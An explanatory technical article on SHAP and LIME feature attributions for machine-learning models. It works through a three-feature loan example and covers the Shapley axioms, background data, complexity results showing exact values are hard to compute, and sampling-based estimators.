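# The cost and instability of SHAP and other model-agnostic feature attributions, and when instability matters

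## What SHAP and LIME compute

SHAP and LIME explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each takes a trained model and one input, such as a loan applicant's record, and returns a score for each feature. A feature is one item of the input, such as income or the number of late payments. A positive score means the feature raised the model's output relative to some comparison, and a negative score means it lowered it. The full list of scores is called an *attribution*. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies lending, healthcare and public services as fields where organisations treat such explanations as authoritative, using them to justify outcomes to the people concerned, guide human reviewers and show regulators that they comply with the rules. Exact scores usually take too much computation, so software estimates them, and two estimates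 for the same person can differ. Scores can also differ because the exact answer has changed.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Both are now standard tools. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited the LIME paper by January 2025.

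SHAP and LIME are post-hoc methods, which explain a model that has already been trained, without changing it. They are also local, explaining one prediction rather than the model's behaviour in general. Both are *model-agnostic*, needing only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, so the same code can explain a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a vendor's system that the user cannot inspect. One run of the model on one input is a *model evaluation*, the unit for measuring how much computation an attribution takes. Because both methods rely entirely on the model's outputs for the inputs they try, the choice of those inputs affects the result.

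Even the simplest attribution involves a choice of baseline. In a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$, the natural score for feature $i$ is $\beta_i x_i$. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) observe in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this score implicitly compares the person with someone whose value for the feature is zero. Interactions between features add a further difficulty, because the effect of one feature then depends on the values of the others.

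### A loan application with three features

Suppose a lender's model has three yes-or-no features. L is 1 if the applicant has late payments, U is 1 if the applicant uses a large share of their card limit, and H is 1 if their credit history is short. Each is 0 otherwise. The model's output is a risk score:

$$f = 0.10 + 0.20L + 0.18U + 0.12UH$$

The last term is an interaction. A short history adds 0.12 to the risk, but only for someone who also has high card use. The applicant has all three risk factors, (1,1,1), and scores 0.60, compared with 0.10 for a reference record with none of them, (0,0,0). An attribution has to divide the difference of 0.50 among the three features. Late payments account for 0.20 of it and card use for at least 0.18. The remaining 0.12 comes from U and H jointly, so any method needs a rule for dividing it.

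To measure what a feature contributes, one would like to run the model without it. Most models cannot run with a gap in the input, so another value has to stand in. A feature is *absent* when such a substitute replaces the applicant's own value. A *coalition* is a set of features that keep the applicant's values while all the others are absent, and a *value function* $v$ is the rule that gives each coalition $S$ a number. The simplest rule takes every substitute from one reference record $x'$:

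$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $x_S$ contains the applicant's values for the features in the coalition $S$, and $x'_{N \setminus S}$ contains the reference values for the rest. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call the resulting attribution Baseline Shapley. Three features give eight coalitions, and each additional feature doubles the number.

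| Coalition S | Record run through the model (L, U, H) | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | 0.10 |
| L | (1,0,0) | 0.30 |
| U | (0,1,0) | 0.28 |
| H | (0,0,1) | 0.10 |
| L, U | (1,1,0) | 0.48 |
| L, H | (1,0,1) | 0.30 |
| U, H | (0,1,1) | 0.40 |
| L, U, H | (1,1,1) | 0.60 |

Adding H to the empty coalition leaves the value unchanged, but adding it to a coalition that already contains U raises the value by 0.12. The contribution of a short history therefore depends on whether U is already present, and a single score for H has to be some average of 0 and 0.12.

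### The Shapley formula

The averaging rule comes from cooperative game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's marginal contribution is the extra profit when they join a given group of colleagues, and their Shapley value is a weighted average of that extra profit over all possible groups. With features in place of employees and $d$ features in total, the score of feature $i$ is

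$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

If we add the features one at a time in random order, with all orders equally likely, the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is therefore the average change in $v$ when we add $i$.

For three features the weight is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when it has one member and 1/3 when it has two. For card use, taking the coalitions in the order none, L, H and then L with H, the sum is

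$$\phi_U = \tfrac13(0.28-0.10) + \tfrac16(0.48-0.30) + \tfrac16(0.40-0.10) + \tfrac13(0.60-0.30)$$

$$= 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.24$$

Late payments add 0.20 to every coalition they join, so $\phi_L = 0.20$. A short history adds nothing to the empty coalition or to L, and 0.12 to U and to L with U, which gives

$$\phi_H = \tfrac16(0.12) + \tfrac13(0.12) = 0.06$$

The three scores sum to 0.50, the full difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the reference record. The rule splits the 0.12 equally between U and H because the amount is credited to whichever of the two is added later, and each is added later in half of the orders.

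The 0.06 attributed to H is half the effect of changing H alone. If the applicant's history were long and everything else stayed the same, the model's score would fall by 0.12, from 0.60 to 0.48. The Shapley value is smaller because it also averages over orders in which H is added before U and contributes nothing.

### Why this average and no other

Four conditions, usually called axioms, single out the Shapley formula.

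- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the full difference that needs explaining: $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ containing neither, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
- **Null player.** A feature that never changes the value gets zero. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
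- **Linearity.** If a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. If $u = a\,v + b\,w$ for some numbers $a$ and $b$, then $\phi_i(u) = a\,\phi_i(v) + b\,\phi_i(w)$.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a short argument that the axioms determine the attributions uniquely. Take a game whose value is 1 if every member of some set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ get 0 by the null-player axiom, and each member of $T$ gets $1/|T|$ by symmetry and efficiency. Every value function that starts from zero is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its attributions too. Subtracting the loan model's starting value of 0.10 leaves a sum of this kind, with weights of 0.20 for $T = \{L\}$, 0.18 for $T = \{U\}$ and 0.12 for $T = \{U, H\}$. The attributions are therefore 0.20 for L, 0.18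 + 0.06 = 0.24 for U and 0.06 for H, with no need to average over coalitions.

Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a different set of conditions. They introduced one of these, consistency, to the discussion of explanations. It requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition.

The axioms determine unique scores only once there is a value function, and a machine-learning model does not come with one. Chen and colleagues write that models "are not coalitional games by default". Someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent, and each decision yields its own unique Shapley values.

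### Background data

A single reference record is often hard to justify, because no one customer is a neutral standard for all the others. The usual remedy is to average over many records. *Background data* are the records whose values stand in for absent features, and against which the prediction is therefore compared. With $Z$ for a record drawn from the background distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the value function becomes

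$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[f(x_S,\, Z_{N \setminus S})\bigr]$$

In practice, the software computes a coalition's value by replacing the coalition's features in each background record with the applicant's values, running the model on the resulting records and averaging the outputs. The value of the empty coalition is therefore the model's average output over the background, and the scores sum to the applicant's prediction minus that average. In the loan example, the background is one record, (0,0,0). According to the SHAP package's documentation, users with small problems can use the whole training set as the background, while those with larger problems should consider a single reference value or a summary made by k-means, a clustering procedure that replaces many records with a few typical ones.

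Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP values with a different average. Their value function was the model's expected output *given* the applicant's values on the coalition, so substitutes would come only from people who resemble the applicant on those features. Such conditional averages are hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee proposed an approximation that treats the features as independent, which gives the formula above. The package's general-purpose estimator computes this marginal version. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

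Conditional attributions can differ greatly from those computed with a reference record or a marginal average. Sundararajan and Najmi give a model that outputs $y^2$ and ignores a second feature, $x$. Almost all of their data have $x = 1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2, so the average output is close to 2.5. For the rare record with $x = 5$ and $y = 5$, the output is 25. Either value alone identifies this record, so the conditional version splits the difference of about 22.5 equally, giving about 11.25 each to $y$ and the unused $x$. The other two methods give $x$ zero. Both results satisfy the null-player axiom, because $x$ is a null player in every value function here except the conditional one.

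For a fixed model, input and value function, the Shapley formula gives exactly one attribution, the *target*. An *estimator* approximates the target from a limited number of model evaluations. Chen and colleagues sorted 24 published algorithms by how they remove features and how they estimate the resulting values. In everyday use, "SHAP" refers to both the target and the estimator, and reported "SHAP values" are usually one estimate of one possible target.

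### LIME as a weighted linear fit

LIME approximates the model near one input with a simpler model whose coefficients a person can read. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model diagnoses a patient with flu, and LIME shows sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, each with a weight.

The procedure starts by making many altered copies of the input. Each copy has a mask $z'$, a row of ones and zeros in which 1 means that the copy keeps a feature and 0 that it replaces it. The model then scores every copy $z$. Next, LIME gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original, commonly $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where the width $\sigma$ determines how quickly distant copies lose influence. Finally it fits a linear function $g(z') = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z'_i$ by minimising

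$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The term $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations, in practice by limiting how many features the explanation can use. The coefficients $w_i$ are the attribution. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, explaining a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 altered copies took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. Most of the difference comes from how long each model takes per evaluation.

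LIME's scores for the loan applicant differ from the Shapley values. This example uses each of the eight masks equally often, takes replacements from the reference record, omits the penalty and sets $\sigma = 1$, with $D^2$ equal to the number of replaced features. The unaltered record then has weight 1, a record with one replaced feature about 0.37, and the full reference record about 0.05. The fitted coefficients are 0.200 for L, 0.268 for U and 0.088 for H. Card use and short history both score higher than under Shapley because the weights favour copies in which the other feature is still present, and the interaction contributes only when both are present. The scores sum to about 0.56, while the Shapley values sum to 0.50. The fitted linear model predicts 0.591 for the applicant, compared with the original model's output of 0.600.

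The scores depend on the width $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ grows, the scores for U and H approach 0.24 and 0.06, which equal the Shapley values in this small model. As $\sigma$ shrinks, they approach 0.30 and 0.12, the drop in the model's output when the applicant loses only that feature. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME because its weights are chosen heuristically and in general do not reproduce the Shapley values or make the scores add up. They derived a weighting that does both and used it to build the Kernel SHAP estimator.

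For numerical tables, the standard LIME software also cuts each feature's range into bins, four by default. A mask entry is 1 when the altered copy falls into the same bin as the original, so the coefficient applies to a condition such as "income between 20,000 and 35,000" rather than to income itself. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that, for this default version with an ordinary least-squares fit and many altered copies, the coefficients are close with high probability to values given by an explicit formula in terms of the model and LIME's settings. The distinction between target and estimate therefore applies to LIME as well. The random copies produce estimation error, while the bins and the width $\sigma$ help define the target, much as the value function does for SHAP.

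### Where an attribution can change

Ribeiro and colleagues expected their weighting to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but Knab and colleagues later listed instability among five recurring problems with the method. They trace it to small changes in the input, how copies of the input are altered, sampling, repeated runs and the underlying model, and say that the person who receives the explanation cannot tell which of these is responsible.

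In the loan example, late payments can move into first place because of sampling error or because the input changed. If an estimator draws a single order of arrival, and U happens to come before H, it returns 0.20 for late payments, 0.18 for card use and 0.12 for short history. Card use should come first, at 0.24 in the target, so the estimate is wrong, and drawing more orders will shrink the error. If the lender instead finds a mistake in the file and corrects H to 0, the exact scores against the same reference record become 0.20, 0.18 and 0. Late payments again come first, but this ranking is correct, so further sampling will not restore the old one.

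| What differs between two attributions | Target | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions sampled | Same | The estimator draws other orders of arrival |
| Background rows sampled | Same, if the whole population defines it | The lender draws another 100 records from one customer file |
| Background population chosen | Different | A reference record that already has high card use leaves U with a score of zero |
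| Input | Different | The lender corrects H from 1 to 0 |
| Trained model | Different | Retraining gives the risk formula other coefficients |

The entry for background rows depends on what the lender meant to compute. If the lender wants to compare against all of its customers, 100 randomly drawn records give one estimate of that target, and another 100 give another estimate of it. If the lender instead chooses those 100 records as the comparison itself, replacing them changes the target. Hwang and colleagues take the view that randomly sampled rows approximate the Shapley values for the full training data, while a k-means summary defines its own target. A lender that switches from random rows to a k-means summary may therefore get steadier scores for a slightly different target.

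## Why exact Shapley values are expensive to compute

The Shapley formula uses the values of all $2^d$ coalitions of $d$ features, and each value takes one model evaluation per background row. With $K$ rows, an exact attribution for one person costs about

$$K \times 2^d$$

model evaluations. (The full coalition needs only one, because it leaves nothing to replace.) All $d$ scores come from the same coalition values, so computing a single score this way takes as many evaluations as computing all of them.

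How long this takes depends on the model. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) timed the SHAP package's exact routine on neural networks for tabular data, using 100 background rows and a 48 GB graphics processor. The largest case that fitted in memory had $2^{20}$ coalitions and took a median of 9 seconds, or about 11.7 million evaluations per second. The table uses that speed and a slower one, 10,000 evaluations per second, to estimate running times for three numbers of features.

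| Features | Model evaluations with K = 100 | At 11.7 million per second | At 10,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102,400 | 0.01 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 104,857,600 | 9 seconds | 2.9 hours |
| 30 | 107,374,182,400 | 2.6 hours | 2,983 hours, or about four months |

These times are for one person. Using fewer background rows helps only a little, because going from 100 rows to one divides the computing time by 100, but adding seven features multiplies it by 128.

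Some of this work can be skipped without losing accuracy. By linearity, an attribution against 100 rows is the average of 100 attributions against one row each. If the applicant and a row have the same value for a feature, that feature is a null player in the comparison and scores zero. If they differ on only 12 of 30 features, the comparison takes $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ evaluations instead of about a billion. This works well for yes-or-no features but less well for features like income, because two people rarely have exactly the same income.

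### A slow method and a hard problem

The obvious method may be slow while a better one is fast. In a linear model, adding feature $i$ to any coalition changes the average output by the same amount, so the Shapley value is simply

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \bar z_i)$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the feature's average in the background data. Thirty features take thirty subtractions and thirty multiplications, while going through the coalitions would take 107 billion model evaluations to reach the same answer.

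That shortcut requires knowing that the model is linear. Without that knowledge, a model-agnostic method must evaluate every coalition to guarantee the exact answer, because every coalition's value has a non-zero weight in the formula. In the loan example, suppose the software evaluates seven of the eight coalitions and omits the one containing only card use and short history. If that coalition's value were 0.46 instead of 0.40, the scores for late payments, card use and short history would change from 0.20, 0.24 and 0.06 to 0.18, 0.25 and 0.07, but the seven evaluated values would stay the same. According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), users of model-agnostic methods have to estimate Shapley values once the number of features is medium to large.

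A method that uses the model's internals, such as a network's weights or a tree's splits, might be faster. Whether it can be is a question for complexity theory, where a method counts as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With $d = 30$ features, the polynomial $d^3$ is 27,000 and the exponential $2^d$ is about 1.07 billion.

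Complexity theorists usually argue that a problem is hard by showing that a fast method for it would also solve other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Many of those problems ask whether a solution exists, where any proposed solution can be checked quickly, such as whether some combination of true and false values makes a given logical formula true. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem of this kind. It is *#P-hard* (pronounced "sharp P hard") if a fast method for it would also let us quickly count the solutions to any such problem. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because the count shows whether there are any solutions. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard or #P-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

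### From Shapley values to counting

*The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2020) showed that exact Shapley values are at least as hard to compute as a counting problem. The argument uses little more than the efficiency axiom. It starts with a model $M$ that has $n$ yes-or-no features and outputs 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Absent features take random values, with all combinations equally likely.

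1. With every feature absent, the model's average output is the share of all inputs that it accepts. If it accepts $A$ of the $2^n$ possible inputs, then $v(\varnothing) = A/2^n$.
2. With every feature present, the value is the model's output for the input being explained, $M(x)$, which takes one evaluation.
3. By efficiency, the scores add up to the difference: $\sum_i \phi_i = M(x) - A/2^n$.
4. Rearranging gives the count:

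$$A = 2^n\Bigl(M(x) - \sum_i \phi_i\Bigr)$$

Anyone who could compute the $n$ scores quickly could therefore count the accepted inputs quickly. For logical formulas and circuits in general, counting them is #P-hard, so computing the scores is #P-hard too.

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy model that decides whether a conference accepts a paper. A paper must follow the guidelines and contain either a deep theoretical result or both a new framework and nice applications. The model accepts five of the 16 possible papers. For an accepted paper that has everything except the deep result, the SHAP scores are 23/64 for following the guidelines, 15/64 each for the framework and the applications, and −9/64 for the missing result. The scores sum to 11/16, and $16 \times (1 - 11/16) = 5$, the number of papers the model accepts.

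The argument works only with exact scores because its last step multiplies their sum by $2^n$. With 30 features, an error of 0.001 in the sum would change the count by more than a million. Attributions accurate enough for any practical use could therefore still be too inaccurate for counting.

### Which models are hard

If the features are independent, computing the Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to a polynomial amount of extra work, as *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proved. One direction follows from the efficiency property, since subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from the prediction gives the expected output.

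The other direction works because a coalition's Shapley weight depends only on its size, so it is enough to know the total value of all coalitions of each size, with and without the feature of interest. Suppose every other feature keeps the applicant's value with probability $q$ and otherwise takes a random one. The model's expected output is then a weighted sum of those totals, with weights that depend on $q$. Computing this expected output for enough different values of $q$ gives a set of linear equations that can be solved for the totals.

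For linear regression and decision trees, the expected output is easy to compute, so the Shapley values are too. Logistic regression is an exception. It converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability using an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, and Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing the average of that probability is #P-hard even when all inputs are equally likely. Their proof starts from the problem of counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals. The computation is at least as hard for neural networks built from sigmoid units. The weighted sum in logistic regression, known as the log-odds, is linear, so a lender can compute exact Shapley values for it almost instantly, but those values divide up the log-odds rather than the probability of default.

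Features are seldom independent, and the obvious alternative to assuming they are is to use the data table itself as the distribution. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that computing exact Shapley values with the conditional value function is then also #P-hard, even for a model that only returns one of its features. One pass through the table gives the model's overall average, but each coalition can select a different set of rows that match the applicant.

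The marginal version is much easier to compute for some models. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the three common value functions across several kinds of model. The table summarises some of its results, along with one from Van den Broeck and colleagues in the bottom-right entry. "Fast" means polynomial time, and "hard" means that no polynomial-time method exists under standard assumptions.

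| Model | One reference record | Marginal, background table | Conditional, independent features | Conditional, data table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Fast | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Decision tree | Fast | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Tree ensemble, summed output | Fast | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Tree ensemble, class decided by vote | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Sigmoid neural network | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

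For the models in the first three rows, the reference-record and marginal versions remain fast to compute even when the feature distribution is a hidden Markov model, which allows features to depend on one another.

Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for neural networks even with a single reference record, so the difficulty does not come from averaging over background data. Marzouk and colleagues proved this using weighted voting, where each voter has a number of votes and a motion passes if it reaches a quota. Deciding whether a particular voter can ever change the result is computationally hard. A sigmoid network with one feature per voter can closely reproduce the vote, and you can then tell from the size of a feature's Shapley value whether the corresponding voter can ever change the result.

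### Why a vote is harder than a sum

Two ensembles of the same trees can fall into different rows of the table, depending on how they combine the trees' outputs. If an ensemble sums or averages the outputs, then by linearity we can explain each tree separately and sum or average the scores. A single tree is easy to explain because every input ends in exactly one of its leaves. If the ensemble instead outputs the class that most trees vote for, the effect of one tree's vote depends on all the other votes, so adding up separate explanations no longer works.

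Marzouk and colleagues showed that a majority vote over small trees can encode an NP-hard problem. They start with a logical formula made of $m$ clauses, all of which must hold, where each clause involves at most three yes-or-no variables. Deciding whether any combination of values satisfies such a formula is a standard NP-hard problem. For each clause, they build a small tree that votes 1 only when the clause holds and an extra switch feature is on. They then add $m - 1$ trees that always vote 0. A majority of the $2m - 1$ trees therefore requires all $m$ clause trees to vote 1, so the ensemble outputs 1 exactly when the switch is on and the whole formula holds.

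The input to be explained has every variable set to 1, and the reference record has every variable set to 0. The coalitions of the original variables therefore cover every possible combination of values. Turning the switch on raises the output from 0 to 1 for combinations that satisfy the formula and changes nothing for the others, so the switch's Shapley value is positive if the formula has a solution and zero if it doesn't. Deciding whether this one score is above zero is NP-hard, even though every tree in the ensemble is tiny.

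*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) found the same divide in generalised additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature. When every feature has a small fixed set of possible values, Shapley values for the sum take polynomial time to compute, but applying a cut-off to the sum makes the problem #P-hard. It becomes manageable again if the model's coefficients have low precision. For example, if every answer on a credit scorecard earns a whole number of points and the total cannot exceed a few hundred, a program can count how many combinations of answers lead to each total without listing the combinations.

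This means a lender can often explain a score much more easily than the decision made from it. The two explanations also measure different things, so a feature can contribute a lot to an applicant's score without ever moving anyone across the cut-off.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies neural networks whose weights and internal signals are all +1 or −1. Computing exact Shapley values for these networks is hard even with one hidden layer, but it takes polynomial time if the layers stay below a fixed width, regardless of depth. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) extends the hardness results to functions that rank items, again using counting problems. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) applies them to an index of how reliable explanations are, which is #P-hard to compute because it requires exact Shapley values.

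### Ways to get an exact answer

The best-known fast method is TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and other researchers published in 2020 for decision trees and sums of trees. It is fast because it uses the structure of the trees. For one reference record and one leaf, a mix of the applicant's values and the reference values reaches the leaf only if it passes every split on the way there. For $a$ of the features on the path, only the applicant's value passes, so those features must be present. For $b$ others, only the reference value passes, so those must be absent. Features for which both values pass make no difference, and if neither value passes for some feature, no mix reaches the leaf.

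If features arrive in random order, a feature that must be present opens the way to the leaf when it arrives after the other $a - 1$ and before all $b$. The leaf therefore adds

$$\text{leaf value} \times \frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}$$

to that feature's score. By the same reasoning, it subtracts its value times $a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$ from the score of each feature that must be absent. The interaction in the loan model, $0.12UH$, corresponds to a tree with one non-zero leaf, worth 0.12, which a record reaches only with both card use and short history present. Here $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, so each feature gets half, or 0.06, as before.

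An ensemble of 500 trees with 32 leaves each has 16,000 leaves, so running TreeSHAP against 100 background rows takes 1.6 million small leaf calculations, whether the model has 10 features or 30. TreeSHAP needs access to the trees themselves, so it cannot explain a vendor's system that returns only scores. It also has no equivalent guarantee for an ensemble's majority vote.

Whether exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time also depends on the value function. Marzouk and colleagues confirm that TreeSHAP computes marginal Shapley values in polynomial time when the distribution is a table of background data. For conditional Shapley values, Van den Broeck and colleagues gave an example in which the published algorithm returns the wrong answer, and their hardness result implies that no polynomial-time correction exists under standard assumptions.

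Arenas and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for computing exact Shapley values on a class of logic circuits that includes yes-or-no decision trees. Researchers have converted some random forests and binary neural networks into such circuits, but the conversion can itself take a lot of computation.

A simpler option for users of model-agnostic methods is to keep the number of features small. But a ten-feature replacement for a 30-feature model is a different model and may make different predictions.

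Grouping features avoids retraining. The user divides 30 features into, say, ten blocks, such as income, existing debts and payment history, and treats each block as one player that is entirely present or entirely absent. This reduces the number of evaluations from 107 billion to 102,400. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) divides the gap between modelled and actual credit losses among just three players, which requires only eight quantities and took at most one to two seconds to calculate in tests.

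A block gets one score, so an applicant may learn that payment history counted against them but not which part of it. Grouping also changes the quantity being computed. Suppose an effect of 0.12 appears only when three particular features are all present. Scored separately, each feature gets 0.04. If two of them form a block, the block gets 0.06, less than their combined 0.08, and the remaining feature's score rises from 0.04 to 0.06. Both calculations are exact, but the result depends on how someone chose to group the features.

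### What worst-case hardness leaves open

A hardness result describes the most difficult models in a class as they grow larger, so it is a poor guide to how much computation a specific model needs. Computing exact Shapley values for ten features takes little computation even for a model from a #P-hard class, and a large model may have enough structure to allow a shortcut.

Boetius and colleagues found such shortcuts in neural networks. Their method divides the coalitions into groups, for example those with and without a certain feature, and calculates lower and upper bounds on the network's output for each group. If the bounds are equal, every coalition in the group has the same value, so the method doesn't have to evaluate them one by one. Otherwise it splits the group again. An image of a handwritten digit, divided into 64 blocks of pixels, had more than $10^{19}$ coalitions. The method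 still found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds because the network's output was constant across many of them.

Results on tabular data were more mixed. The method computed exact values for up to $2^{25}$ coalitions, taking a median of 316 seconds at that size. On a dataset with 60 features, it bounded every score to within 10 per cent of the network's output in 13 seconds, but it did not reach 1 per cent within the ten-minute limit. It failed to produce tight bounds on three datasets with fewer features, so the number of features is a poor guide to how hard a given network will be. Like TreeSHAP, the method needs access to the model's internals.

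Approximation is often easier than exact computation, but this depends on how the error is measured. Arenas and colleagues studied rules that accept an input if it meets any one of a list of conditions, such as "A and B" or "C". For such rules, a fast randomised method can estimate the number of accepted inputs to within any chosen percentage. They proved that, under standard assumptions, no such method exists for the rules' Shapley values. The simplest version of the proof adds a new feature that is enough for acceptance on its own. This feature's Shapley value is exactly zero if the original rule already accepted every input, and positive otherwise. An estimate within 10 per cent of the true value would be zero only in the first case, so it would reveal whether the original rule accepts every input, which is itself a hard problem.

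The positive score in that proof can be far too small to matter to an applicant. An error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 would usually be acceptable, and the proof does not rule out a fast method with that accuracy. Averaging over randomly chosen coalitions can be such a method when the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, though its estimates have some random error.

Arenas and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can always tell which of two features has the higher score, even for rules in which no condition is negated. A moderately accurate estimate still ranks two features correctly when their scores are far apart, but it may not when the scores are nearly equal. A lender that reports only the top few reasons could then name the wrong one.

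## Errors from sampling feature combinations

Most software evaluates only some of the coalitions to avoid the computation that exact Shapley values require. If the model, the applicant and the background data stay fixed, each coalition has one value, so the exact Shapley values are fixed too. Any difference between two runs is then estimation error caused by sampling different coalitions.

### Permutation sampling

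The simplest estimator follows directly from the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders of arrival.

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Start from the empty coalition, add the features one at a time, and record how much each one changes the value.
3. Repeat with new random orders, and average each feature's recorded changes.

Each order gives one contribution for every feature and requires evaluating $d - 1$ new coalitions, because all orders share the empty and full ones. The estimates are unbiased, meaning their average over all possible runs equals the target.

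In the loan example, late payments (L) contribute 0.20 in every order. High card use (U) contributes 0.18 if it comes before short history (H) and 0.30 if it comes after, with equal chance. If U comes after H in $k$ of $m$ orders, its estimated score is

$$0.18 + 0.12\,\frac{k}{m}$$

The exact score is 0.24, so U should rank above L. The estimate reverses the ranking when it falls below 0.20, which happens when $k/m$ is less than one-sixth. With four orders, U must come first every time, which has a probability of $(1/2)^4$, or 1 in 16. With ten orders, $k$ must be 0 or 1, which has a probability of $11/1024$, or about 1 per cent.

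No one needs to sample a model with eight coalitions, but the same reasoning applies to large models. Take two features whose exact scores differ by a gap $\Delta$. Let $s$ be the spread, meaning the standard deviation across orders of the difference between their contributions. Averaging $m$ independent orders reduces the standard error of that difference to $s/\sqrt{m}$. For the gap to be $z$ standard errors wide, the number of orders must be

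$$m = \left(\frac{z\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

In the loan example $s = 0.06$ and $\Delta = 0.04$, so the gap equals two standard errors after nine feature orders. If the coefficient for late payments were 0.236 instead of 0.20, the gap would shrink to 0.004 and the number of orders needed would rise to 900. In a model with 30 features and 100 background rows, 900 orders take about 2.6 million model evaluations. Most of the computation therefore goes to separating near-ties. For a list of the top four features, the gap that matters is between fourth and fifth place.

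### Kernel SHAP's regression

Kernel SHAP, the estimator that Lundberg and Lee proposed, obtains all the scores at once from a regression. It looks for the additive function that best matches the coalition values, minimising

$$\sum_{\varnothing \neq S \neq N} w(S)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

subject to the constraint that the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. With every coalition included, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With three features all six weights are equal, and the fit looks like this:

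| Coalition | Value above the empty coalition | Sum of its members' scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| U | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| H | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| L, U | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| L, H | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| U, H | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

An additive function cannot reproduce the interaction between U and H, so some differences remain even at the exact answer.

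Now suppose the estimator draws only two coalitions, U alone and L with U. Scores of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.12 for L, U and H fit the values of both coalitions exactly and satisfy the constraint, but they rank L first. A good fit to the sampled coalitions is therefore no evidence that the scores are right.

*Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2024) describes how the SHAP package chooses which coalitions to evaluate. The recommended budget for $d$ features is $2d + 2{,}048$ coalitions, which for 30 features is 2,108 out of about a billion. The package first evaluates all coalitions with one feature present or one absent, then all those with two present or two absent, and so on as long as the budget and the weights allow. It uses the remaining budget on coalitions drawn at random.

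Unlike permutation sampling, Kernel SHAP is not strictly unbiased. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Shapley Values* that there is always some chance a random sample won't determine a unique solution. In a four-feature test, they found that the average error was negligible when the sample did determine one. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) offers a strictly unbiased version, but it is less accurate than the original, according to Musco and Witter (2024) in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*.

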